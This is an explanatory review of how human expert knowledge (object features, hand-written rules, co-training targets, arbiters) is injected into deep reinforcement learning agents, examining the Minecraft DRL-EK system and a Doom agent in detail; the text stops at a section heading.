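# Injecting human expert knowledge into deep reinforcement learning agents: what it buys and where it falls short

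## Learning from raw pixels and what a human expert can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Nobody gives it the right answers, but it gradually favours actions that lead to more reward. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network inside the agent so that it can work from complex inputs such as screen images. These agents have learned to play many video games from the picture and the score alone, but they often need millions of actions to learn a game that a person picks up in minutes.

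Knowledge injection is one response to that problem. A person who knows the task states part of what they know, such as which objects matter, what to do near an enemy, or which moves never to make. A designer then builds this knowledge into the agent alongside the reward. How much it can help depends on what an unaided agent has to learn.

### The learning problem

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment answers with a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its way of choosing: for every state, a probability for each action. Its aim is a large return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

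R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 points now.

Many methods learn values first and get the policy from them. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew Q would simply take the action with the highest value. It starts out not knowing Q, and the Bellman equation gives it a way to estimate it: the value of an action equals the expected reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. So after every step the agent can compute a target,

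y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′,

and move its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards y. The target contains the agent's own estimate of the next state. Only the reward r ties the calculation to anything that really happened.

Suppose the only reward is one point for reaching a door. With one-step updates, the agent's first success raises the value of only the last action. The action before it gains value on a later visit, and so on back to the start. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) gives this as a reason one-step updates can be slow. The paper instead adds up the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate for the rest, which carries a reward back that many steps at once.

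### From screen images to actions

A table of Q-values doesn't work when every screen image is a different state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which replaces the table with a convolutional network, whose layers scan an image for local patterns. The program shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show the full situation. The network then outputs one Q-value per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability it acts at random so that it keeps exploring. It stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. Using the same design and settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier methods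 on six of seven Atari games and an expert human on three, after training for 10 million frames.

However, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

Actor-critic methods learn a policy directly. In A3C, the method of the 2016 paper, one stack of convolutional layers feeds two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current state. The advantage measures how much better the agent does than the critic estimated. Training makes the chosen action more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Many copies of the agent play in parallel, which provides the varied experience that DQN gets from its memory. Because the actor and critic share their lower layers, improving those layers for one task can help the other.

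Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a later actor-critic method that discourages large changes to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to train several times on each batch of experience, which tends to change the policy too much. PPO therefore computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and typically removes the incentive to raise this ratio above 1.2 when the action looks good, or to lower it below 0.8 when the action looks bad. For example, if an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out well, raising its probability beyond 0.12 doesn't improve the training objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, the version with this limit had an average normalized score of 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, though it was negative only because of a very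 poor result on one task.

All these methods learn both to see and to act from the same sparse reward signal. An image classifier gets a correct label for every picture, while a pixel learner gets only one number per step, usually zero. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that the delay between an action and its reward can be thousands of steps. From these rewards, the agent has to learn which pixels make up an enemy and how to respond to it. If the reward comes only when the task is complete, the agent has to complete it by chance before it has anything to learn from. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, expects prior knowledge to be potentially valuable in this setting.

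De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017) show the difference between the two jobs in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded a non-expert playing five rounds each of Pong, Freeway and Beamrider, about 11,000 frames per game, and trained a network to predict the player's actions from the image. They then used the network's layers as the starting point for DQN and A3C. Learning sped up in five of the six combinations. The exception was A3C on Freeway, where the plain agent was already failing because it explored too little, and better vision didn't fix that. An expert who wants to help therefore has to know which of the two jobs is holding the agent back.

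### Measuring how fast an agent learns

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. Researchers report it in several ways, and the choice of measure matters.

One way is to fix the budget and compare scores. The Atari 100k benchmark, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it, allows 100,000 interactions on each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. A common scale then sets a random player at 0 and a human at 1:

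normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

Recent agents still do poorly on some of these games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best agent averages 1,204.5 points on Alien, about 15% of the way from the random score of 184.8 to the human score of 7,128. On Amidar the figure is about 16%. These are only two of the 26 games.

The final score measures how good the agent is after long training, regardless of how quickly it learned. The area under the learning curve averages performance over all of training, so an agent that learns early benefits even if a slower one catches up. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that runs from 0, for an agent never better than random, to 1, for one that reaches the best observed performance at the first check and stays there. Because the top of that scale is the best result within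 the study, scores from different studies aren't comparable.

These measures can disagree about the same training runs. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two rivals on 49 Atari games, including ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay memory. Measured by average reward over all of training, PPO did best on 30 games and ACER on 18, but over the last 100 episodes ACER did best on 28 and PPO on 19. PPO learned faster, while ACER more often finished with the higher score, and a paper that reported only one measure would have missed this difference.

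Other measures describe the start of the learning curve. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the jumpstart, which is performance before any learning on the task, and the time to reach a chosen threshold. De la Cruz and colleagues found that leaving out the final layer of their pre-trained network in Pong removed the jumpstart but did not increase the time to converge, so the lasting benefit was in the hidden layers.

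Another measure is the solve rate, the share of independent training runs in which the agent learns to complete the task. It matters most when reward is rare, because each run then either finds the reward or never starts learning. If a hint raised the number of successful runs from three in ten to nine in ten, the best run might still score the same as before, and reporting only that run would hide the improvement.

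None of this accounts for the expert's time. Learning curves for agents with injected knowledge nearly always leave out the hours somebody spent writing the rules. Work on transfer has a similar gap. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes studies that count practice on earlier tasks as part of the agent's training time from studies that don't.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

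In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied how much knowledge could help in principle by taking it away from people rather than adding it to agents. They call this knowledge "priors", meaning what a player already believes about the world before starting to play.

One study began with a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people who had no instructions finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the bricks, ladders and flames, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A3C had not come close to solving a game of this size after 10 million steps, so the team compared people with a curiosity-driven agent, which earns an extra internal reward for reaching situations it could not predict. This agent took about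 4 million actions on either version.

The gap between the agent and people is thus roughly 1,300 to one with the familiar pictures and 600 to one without them, so recognisable pictures account for about a factor of two here. Most of the human advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from more basic beliefs about objects and movement that the new textures didn't affect, or from better learning.

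The team used a larger game to test these beliefs separately. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, and is rewarded only at the door. A different group of 120 people played each version of the game, and all versions had the same layout, reward and shortest path.

| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
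| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks, so that they have no visible meaning | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed (coins for enemies, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
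| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues masked at once | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

In the original game, nearly everybody went to the key first. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did, which suggests that people had inferred the game's goal from the picture. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. In the hardest version, many players gave up, and the team had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates how hard that version was.

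Facts such as "keys open doors" are the easiest knowledge to write down, and they helped players. But as the order of the rows shows, losing those facts hurt players less than no longer being able to tell that there were objects at all, or to assume that things that look alike behave alike. People rarely put beliefs of that kind into words, so an expert who supplies only rules may leave out the more valuable knowledge.

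The players might also have slowed down because the altered images were harder to look at, apart from any loss of knowledge. To check, Dubey and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven agent on similar versions of the small game, because it couldn't solve the large one. Masking meanings, objects or the look of platforms made no significant difference to the agent, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the time it needed. The team's explanation is that convolutional networks have this one prior built in, because they apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image. A weakness of this check is that the times are averages of five successful runs, so they don't measure how often the agent solved the game.

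Prior knowledge can also do harm. In a very simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards in hidden places, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The researchers built the game to punish this assumption, so the result doesn't show how common such traps are. But it does show how prior knowledge can make people miss rewards, because it speeds them up by making them skip most of what they could try.

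Later work finds the same gap between people and agents that learn from scratch. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participants solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, while double DQN, a refinement of DQN, did not solve any levels. The gap seems to depend largely on learning from scratch. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of AI system with people learning new video games, and found that frontier reasoning models, which start with a great deal of knowledge, matched human behaviour more closely than deep reinforcement learning agents did.

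### Putting knowledge into words, and into the agent

In ordinary supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer. Stated knowledge is supervision in a looser sense, because a person gives the agent information about what to see or do that the task's reward doesn't provide. For example, "that shape is an enemy" can become a label on thousands of frames, and "back away when an enemy is close" can become a recommended action in every state where an enemy is close. These labels and recommendations may be incomplete or wrong, but the agent can usually still check them against the reward.

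Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, distinguish demonstrations, which require the teacher to perform the task, from advice, which does not. They divide advice into general advice, such as rules and constraints, which a person can give in full before learning starts, and contextual advice, such as a shout of "jump now", which only makes sense at a particular moment of play.

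Preference labels require even less of the person. In the usual procedure, described in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A model then infers a reward function from many such choices. Labels on as little as 1% of the agent's actions can be enough. But neither preferences nor demonstrations include the person's reasons, so the learner has to infer them. A stated rule includes the reason, and one sentence can cover many states.

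Expert advice has to be translated into terms the agent can compute, which is harder when the agent learns from pixels. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated football team whose defenders were given two rules before training, to move towards the ball if they were not near it and to kick it if they were. The team did better than one without the rules. Both rules depend on a test for being near the ball. A simulator can supply the answer directly, but an agent that learns from pixels needs somebody to build or train a detector first, and the rules are then only as reliable as that detector.

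Najar and Chetouani count four stages of learning at which advice can enter: the reward, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Bignold and colleagues add changes to what the agent observes and to the actions open to it. For a pixel learner in the key-and-door game, the main possibilities look like this:

- Input: the designer gives the network high-level features, such as "the key is visible", next to the pixels.
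- Training target: the network has to predict those features from the pixels while it learns to act. This is co-training, and the finished agent needs nobody to supply the features.
- Action choice: a rule policy proposes a move ("no key yet, so go to the key"), or a person or another program gives action advice.
- Reward: reward shaping pays a little extra for progress, such as picking up the key. If the extra payment follows differences in a potential, a number for how promising each state is, the best policies stay the same.
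- Exploration: knowledge decides what the agent tries first. Dubey's team suggest steering agents towards objects that stand out from the background.
- Forbidden actions: an action mask rules out certain moves in certain states, such as a jump onto the spikes.

These entry points differ in how far they let the agent depart from the expert's knowledge. A network can learn to ignore a useless input, and a designer can phase out advice during training. A mask is stricter because the agent never tries the forbidden move, so it can't learn that the move was harmless. Designers can also combine several entry points in one agent. For example, the Minecraft food-gathering system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* (2017) adds an object recogniser and a set of rules to an agent that learns from pixels.

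## One system taken apart: object recogniser, rules and pixel learner in Minecraft

The Minecraft system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Boosted by External Knowledge* combines several of these entry points. Nicolas Bougie and Ryutaro Ichise, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, called it DRL-EK, with EK short for external knowledge. Their separate tests of some of its parts give an idea of which kinds of knowledge raised the score and by how much.

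### The task and the four modules

The task runs on Malmo, a Microsoft platform for building experiments inside Minecraft. The agent has 30 seconds to collect food in a field containing 200 objects and four obstacles in random places. There are 20 kinds of food, each worth between −2 points (unhealthy) and +2 points (healthy). The values balance out, so an agent that moves at random should score about 0. Bougie and Ichise estimate from their own tests that a perfect agent would average 9 points, equivalent to four or five of the best foods.

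The agent can turn left or right, move forward or back, jump and crouch. It sees only the view in front of it, so it has to remember food that has gone out of sight. Rewards are frequent, because there is so much food on the ground that even a clumsy agent soon picks some up. The hard part is learning which patches of pixels are worth walking towards, and knowledge about objects should help with that.

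At every step, four modules work together:

1. An object recogniser finds the food in the picture, and a short program turns its findings into high-level features.
2. An A3C agent receives the picture and the features, and proposes an action.
3. A knowledge module receives information about the objects but not the picture, and proposes an action of its own.
4. An arbiter receives the two proposals and chooses what the agent does.

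### From a picture to nine numbers

The recogniser is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a convolutional network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label and a confidence score. Bougie and Ichise trained it on 25,000 images of the 20 foods before the agent started to learn. They chose YOLO because it works in real time, although they knew other recognisers could be more accurate.

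YOLO, the object recogniser, had a mean average precision of 53.47 out of 100. This measure combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged over the kinds of object. About 68% of YOLO's errors were false positives, where it reported a food that wasn't there, and the rest were foods it missed.

The simpler kind of feature, "presence of objects", is a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of food. The list shows that a cookie is in view but not where it is. The designer can leave out foods that don't matter for the task.

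The "important area" features add the location of objects. The program ignores the top half of the picture, which shows only sky, and divides the bottom half into a 3 by 3 grid. The researchers scored each food by hand: +5 for foods they considered healthy, such as meat and fruit, −15 for unhealthy ones, such as cake and cookies, and 0 for the others. A cell's score is the sum of the scores of the objects in it.

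Suppose YOLO finds two fruits in the distance on the right, a piece of meat straight ahead, and a fruit next to a cookie close by on the left. The grid then looks like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Middle | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Near | 5 − 15 = −10 | 0 | 0 |

The near left cell scores −10, lower than an empty cell's 0, even though it contains a fruit. The program then appends the nine scores from each of the two previous frames, which gives the agent 27 numbers and a short memory of what it has just passed. The presence features for the same picture would be "fruit, meat and cookie", and they would stay the same if the cookie moved to the other side.

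The hand-set scores also reflect the designers' judgement about risk, not only the game's rewards. If a fruit is worth +2 points in the game and a cookie −2, collecting one of each earns nothing, the same as walking through an empty cell, but the grid scores a cell containing both at −10. A cell with three fruits and one cookie scores 0, the same as an empty cell, although collecting everything in it would earn 4 points. This caution may be sensible, because the cells are large and an agent that heads for the fruit may well pick up the cookie too.

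The same weights magnify the recogniser's mistakes. If YOLO misidentifies one of the two distant fruits as a cookie, the value of the best cell in the picture drops from 10 to −10.

### Adding the features to the pixel learner

The A3C module shrinks the picture to 200 by 200 pixels and passes it through four convolutional layers. Bougie and Ichise joined the high-level features to the output of the last convolutional layer and fed both into an LSTM, a type of layer that keeps a memory from one step to the next. This memory helps because the agent sees only part of the field. The actor and the critic both take the LSTM's output as their input.

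Because the features are added after the vision layers, they carry useful information from the first episode, before those layers have learned anything. But the agent doesn't have to use them. Judging by the layer sizes, the 27 area scores enter alongside more than 15,000 numbers from the picture, and training determines how much weight each gets.

The drawback is that the recogniser has to keep running for as long as the agent plays. A Doom-playing agent from the same period avoided this with co-training, in which the network learns to predict the features itself.

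After 12,000 episodes, plain A3C averaged 5.6 points, compared with 5.8 with the presence features and 6.1 with the area features. Unlike the presence features, the area features encode where things are and how good the designers think they are. The experiment doesn't test these two additions separately, so the 0.3-point gain over the presence features could have come from the locations, the designers' opinions about food, or both.

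### Rules, or a small network in their place

Bougie and Ichise built the knowledge module in two ways. One is a policy of 43 hand-written rules meant to keep the agent away from bad food. It divides the picture more coarsely, into left, centre, right and other. For example, one rule forbids turning left if there is a cookie on the left. After the rules have removed some actions, the policy picks from the rest using a priority list that puts turning and moving forward first, so that the agent doesn't stand around. The program then estimates the angle and the number of steps, stores the plan, and checks at every step whether the plan still makes sense.

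In the example above, the cookie rules out a left turn, so the agent would turn right or go straight on, depending on how the designers ordered the list. There is good food in both directions.

The rule policy averaged 3.3 points and played at that level from the first episode, when every learning agent was well behind. DQN, which learned from pixels, reached only 3.2 after its full training. However, the rules can't improve with practice, and their results varied widely. The researchers attributed this variation to the difficulty of writing rules for every case, such as food near an obstacle, which the rules handled badly.

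The other version replaces the rules with a small neural network that learns from the area scores alone. It is a dueling network, a variant of DQN that estimates separately how good the state is, V(s), and how much better or worse each action is than the others, A(s, a). It then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

This way, every experience improves the estimate of V(s), whichever action the agent took. The network has three layers of 100 units, tiny compared with one that processes images. It learned quickly for about 3,000 episodes, then levelled off at around 5.4 points.

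This may be the most informative result in the paper because it has a close comparison. A dueling network trained with the same method, but from pixels, had reached only about 4.4 after 12,000 episodes. When another program recognised the objects, the same kind of learner scored a full point higher in far less time, and came close to A3C's 5.6. In this task, learning to interpret the pixels seems to have been a bigger obstacle than learning which actions to take.

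The small network had extra help from its designers, who removed distant objects and detections with a confidence below 0.25. They kept only the ten foods that were dangerous or very healthy, and dropped two that they knew were hard to tell apart. They also searched for the best grid size, number of layers and layer width, which took about four hours of training per combination.

Bougie and Ichise concluded that learning the rules automatically works better than writing them by hand. However, nobody can read what the network has learned, so an expert can't check it or correct its mistakes. The full system used the network instead of the 43 rules, so the if-then rules, which look most like expert knowledge, contributed nothing to the headline result. The expert's only contributions to that system were the table of scores and the choice of which objects to count.

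### Choosing between two proposals

The small network learns fast but levels off, while A3C learns slowly and ends up better. The arbiter's job is to get the best of both. It is another small Q-network, and its input is just the two proposed actions. Its output is a value for every possible action, including actions that neither module proposed. During training it picks action a with probability

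P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ), with the sum over all actions a′.

The temperature τ sets how random the agent's choice of action is. At a high temperature, all actions are about equally likely, and at a low one, the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

Bougie and Ichise recorded the arbiter's choices every 350 episodes. At first it chose the two modules about equally often. Then it chose the knowledge module more often, and later it gradually gave more weight to A3C. This order would be expected from how fast each module learns, and nobody had to schedule the shift.

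However, the arbiter's only input is the pair of actions the two modules propose. Each module has six actions, so there are only 36 possible inputs, and the network is in effect a table with 36 rows. It can learn that jumping tends to bring more reward when the knowledge module proposes going straight and A3C proposes a jump. It can't learn to rely less on the knowledge module near obstacles, because its input doesn't show whether an obstacle is there, except perhaps through the proposed jump. BlendRL, a later system that mixes rules with a neural policy, lets the mixture depend on the state.

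The arbiter also often chose an action that neither module had proposed. The researchers took this, together with the rising score, as a sign that it could partly correct the modules' errors. That could be right, but the arbiter chooses partly at random by design. When the two proposals differ, picking at random among all six actions would mean ignoring both two-thirds of the time. A better test would compare the arbiter with an otherwise identical one that must follow one of the two modules.

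### How much the whole system gains

After 14,000 episodes, the full system scored about 15% more than A3C. That would be roughly 6.4 points, based on A3C's 5.6, or a little more if A3C was still improving after episode 12,000.

| Agent | What it works from | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | about 0 |
| DQN | pixels | 3.2 |
| 43 rules, no learning | recognised objects | 3.3 |
| Dueling network | pixels | 4.4 |
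| Small dueling network | area scores | 5.4 |
| A3C | pixels | 5.6 |
| A3C with presence features | pixels and features | 5.8 |
| A3C with area features | pixels and features | 6.1 |
| Full DRL-EK | all of these sources | about 6.4 |
| Perfect agent (estimate) | | 9 |

The full system closes about a quarter of the gap between A3C and a perfect agent. A3C achieves more than half of that gain with the area features alone. The knowledge module and the arbiter, which make up most of the system, add perhaps 0.3 points at the end of training. They help more at the beginning, when DRL-EK was well ahead of all the other agents, according to the paper.

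Confirming differences this small takes repeated training runs, because two runs of the same deep reinforcement learning method can easily end at different scores. The paper's text doesn't report how many runs each average comes from, or the spread for the main comparison. The one-point difference between the two dueling networks is probably not due to chance alone, but the 0.2-point gain from the presence features might be.

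None of these agents learned quickly by human standards either. Fourteen thousand episodes of 30 seconds are about 117 hours of play.

### What the other agents had to do without

The comparison with A3C also has a fairness problem. The task's reward depends on which foods are healthy. Plain A3C has to discover that cookies are bad by picking them up and losing points, while DRL-EK starts with a table of area scores in which cookies have a score of −15. This is a legitimate use of expert knowledge, since the expert does know it, but the table repeats part of the reward function. The experiment therefore mostly shows that an agent does better when it is given some of that information in advance. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, where the expert knows something useful but can't put a value on every object.

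The recogniser also gives the system an advantage, because it was trained on 25,000 images that the other agents had no access to. The learning curves leave this training out, since they count only episodes of play. Bougie and Ichise did not test two agents that would have made the comparison fairer. One is an A3C agent whose vision layers were first trained on the same images, much as de la Cruz and colleagues pre-trained theirs on human play. The other is an agent that receives the recogniser's boxes and labels without the hand-set scores, which would show what the expert's opinions add to good vision.

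Later work on similar designs has paid more attention to this question. For *SymDQN*, Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) added logic modules to a dueling network and built their experiment around an ablation study, removing modules to find out what each contributes.

### A maze, and scores that change with experience

The original paper includes only the food task. An extended article, *Combining deep reinforcement learning with prior knowledge and reasoning* (2018), tests the method in more than one Minecraft environment. A chapter with the same title in Bougie's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Improved Cognitive Capabilities* (2021), describes a second task in detail.

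In this task the agent has 45 seconds to find a flag in a maze with 30 objects, some of them hazardous. It earns 1 point for reaching the flag, but loses 900 if it runs out of time and 1,000 if it touches a hazard. The full system reached the flag in about 60% of attempts, compared with about 50% for A3C with area features and 40% for plain A3C. These gaps are larger than in the food task, which suggests the approach isn't limited to a single game. But both tasks take place in Minecraft and depend on recognising a short list of known objects.

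The thesis also compares versions of the arbiter on the maze, with five runs each. The Q-network version reached the flag 62.4% of the time. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier that could only choose which module to follow, reached it 42.1% of the time, and choosing between the two proposals at random reached it 37.2% of the time. Performance therefore depends heavily on how the system combines the two sources. With either of the weaker arbiters, it did worse than the 50% that A3C reached with area features and no second source of advice.

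This also gives some support for letting the arbiter overrule both modules, but it isn't conclusive because the two arbiters learned in different ways. Bougie suspected that unreliable training labels hurt the classifier, which had been ahead during the first 4,000 iterations.

The most interesting addition is a way for the agent to correct the expert's scores. Each object starts with its hand-set score, and rewards then change it:

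new score = old score + α · e · r

Here r is the reward, α is a learning rate, and e is the object's eligibility trace, a number that measures how recently the object was involved. The trace halves at every step and goes up by 1 whenever the object is involved. Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent loses 2 points. A cookie with a trace of 1 goes from −15 to −15.2. A fruit that was involved one step earlier has a trace of 0.5, so it changes by half as much, from 5 to 4.9.

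In the food task, A3C averaged 7.3 points with these adjustable scores, compared with 6.1 with fixed scores and 5.6 with no features. Letting the agent revise the expert's scores from experience therefore added 1.2 points, more than twice the 0.5 that the fixed scores had added. The thesis doesn't report a test in which every score starts at zero, which would show whether the expert's starting values matter at all.

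These results are also inconsistent. According to the thesis, the full system now includes the adjustable scores but is still about 15% above A3C, or roughly 6.4 points. A3C with adjustable scores alone is 30% above plain A3C. Taken literally, these figures mean that the knowledge module and the arbiter made the agent worse. The sentence with the 15% figure is unchanged from the original paper, so it may be out of date, but the thesis doesn't explain the mismatch.

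### How much human work it takes

Bougie and Ichise wrote that their approach can move to new tasks "with a very limited amount of human work". They didn't record how long any of the work took, so readers have to judge the claim from what the system needs.

For the food task, somebody had to collect 25,000 images with correct boxes and labels. The paper doesn't explain how. Labelling them by hand at ten seconds an image would take about 69 hours, although a program with access to the game's internal state might be much faster. Somebody also had to score the foods, notice that the top of the picture was only sky, choose the grid, and work out which objects the recogniser confused. The rule policy also needed 43 rules. Most of these choices are specific to this game. A new game with new objects would need a new recogniser and a new table of scores, even if the network design stayed the same.

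Writing down a score for each of 20 foods takes much less effort than having an expert play for hours. The claim that expert knowledge takes little effort to provide is reasonable for the knowledge itself, but much less reasonable if it includes everything that connects the knowledge to the pixels.

Bougie is more cautious in the later thesis, admitting that the original hard-coded rules "may require many modifications" in a new environment and that domain knowledge proved hard to generalize to new tasks. Bougie therefore divides the rule policy into separate files for processing the input, storing the rules and choosing an action, so that a designer can replace one without rewriting the others. This makes the rules easier to move to a new environment but doesn't improve their score in the game, which still averages 3.3 points.

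The next step was to write fewer rules by hand. *Introducing Human Guidance into Reinforcement Learning via Rule-based Representation* (Bougie, 2021) describes an agent whose rules come automatically from existing datasets. A stock-trading agent, for instance, can get its rules from the price histories of other companies. More recently, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli built a system that learns partial policies in simple versions of a task, turns them into logical rules, and uses those rules to guide a deep learner in harder versions.

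## High-level features as inputs and as training targets

A designer can use a high-level feature such as "an enemy is visible" in three ways. The first is to give it to the network as an extra input next to the pixels, as Bougie and Ichise did in Minecraft. The feature then has to be available whenever the agent plays. The second is co-training, where the network learns to predict the feature from the pixels, so the feature is needed only during training. The third is to replace the pixels altogether with a list of objects, but then the agent can't learn about anything missing from the list.

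### A Doom agent that learns to spot enemies

Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom in deathmatch mode, where the aim is to kill as many opponents as possible. The player sees only what is in front of them, so Lample and Chaplot started from a deep recurrent Q-network, a DQN with an LSTM for memory.

This agent did well in simple scenarios where it could only turn or shoot. In deathmatches it fired all the time, whether or not there was anything to hit. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and with a large one the agent never fired. Lample and Chaplot reasoned that the agent couldn't detect enemies accurately.

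They changed the game engine so that every training frame came with yes-or-no labels for what was in view, such as enemies, health packs and weapons. They ended up using only the label for enemies. In their network, the output of the convolutional layers goes to two places. One branch leads through the LSTM to the Q-values. The other leads through a layer of 512 units to p, the predicted probability that an enemy is in the frame. Training reduces the errors of both branches together. In its simplest form, the joint loss is

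L = (y − Q(o, h, a))² − [e · log p + (1 − e) · log(1 − p)]

The first part is the usual Q-learning error, where o is the current frame, h is the LSTM's memory, a is the action and y is the target from the Bellman equation. The second part is the cross-entropy, where e is 1 if an enemy is visible and 0 if not. When an enemy is visible, the cross-entropy adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network puts the probability of an enemy at 0.9, and about 2.3 if it puts the probability at 0.1. The paper describes the loss as a combination of the two parts but gives no weights for them.

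After 65 hours of training, the best kill-to-death ratio was below 2.0 without the enemy label and above 4.0 with it. The finished agent needs only the pixels. When the agent and 20 human players each fought the game's built-in bots, the agent's ratio was 5.12 and the humans averaged 1.52. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so the exact size of the gain from the label is uncertain, but luck alone probably doesn't explain a doubling.

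### Why it matters that the layers are shared

Lample and Chaplot also tried using the same knowledge as an input, by feeding the LSTM features that a separate network predicted. This agent did no better than one without features. They concluded that the benefit comes from sharing the convolutional layers between the two tasks.

The reason is that training adjusts the filters in those convolutional layers only in response to an error. If reward is the only signal, a filter that detects enemies improves only as far as it makes the Q-values more accurate, and early in training the targets for those values are mostly the network's own poor guesses. The enemy label, however, provides a correct answer on every frame. Lample and Chaplot's network could detect enemies with 90% accuracy within a few hours, while training the whole agent took up to a week.

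The shared filters then give the Q-branch more information than the label contains. They respond to particular places in the picture, so their output often includes the enemy's location, which the agent needs in order to aim. A separate predictor indicates only that an enemy is somewhere in view, and it does not improve the agent's own vision layers. This is probably why the extra input failed.

Co-training did not work with every network. An ordinary DQN receives several frames at once, but the label describes only the last one, and Lample and Chaplot never got such a network's detection accuracy above 70%. They could see this early, so they used detection accuracy to choose settings without waiting a week for each result.

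Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar pattern with distances in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016). They trained A3C agents to find a goal in 3D mazes while also predicting a coarse depth map, with 4 by 16 cells and eight distance bands. They report that depth helped significantly more as a training target than as an input. Predicting depth raised the area under the learning curve in all five mazes. It rose from 59.9 to 157.6 in the large maze with a fixed goal, and from 37.0 to 82.1 in the large maze where the goal moved between episodes.

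Some of this gain was indirect. The agent without depth prediction was unstable unless the researchers clipped its rewards, which made an apple worth 1 point count as much as the goal, worth 10. The agent with depth prediction could learn from the full rewards. The figures are averages over the best five of 64 runs, so they don't show how a typical run went.

When Mirowski and colleagues added two more training targets, a second depth prediction and a prediction of whether the agent had been in the same place before, the area under the learning curve fell slightly in all five mazes.

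### Separate networks for fighting and exploring

The Doom agent also uses the human knowledge that a deathmatch has two phases. The player explores to find enemies and supplies, then fights when an enemy appears. Lample and Chaplot trained a network for each phase. The navigation network has only three actions (forward, left and right) and was trained on a map without enemies. During play, the agent switches between the networks based on its enemy prediction, and it also uses the navigation network when it runs out of ammunition.

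They tested the agent with and without the navigation network for 15 minutes on each map:

| | Known map, combat network only | Known map, both networks | New maps, combat network only | New maps, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects collected | 14 | 46 | 62.3 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Kills per death | 4.64 | 5.52 | 3.12 | 6.94 |

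The split improved every measure on the new maps. On the known map, the agent killed fewer enemies, and its kill-to-death ratio rose only because it died less often. That map was small and full of opponents, so the agent had little need to search for them.

The split also reduced "camping", or staying in one spot and waiting for enemies, which a single network tended to do. However, the navigation network also had its own rewards for picking up items and covering distance, and these may have produced some of the effect shown in the table.

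### When an extra input does help

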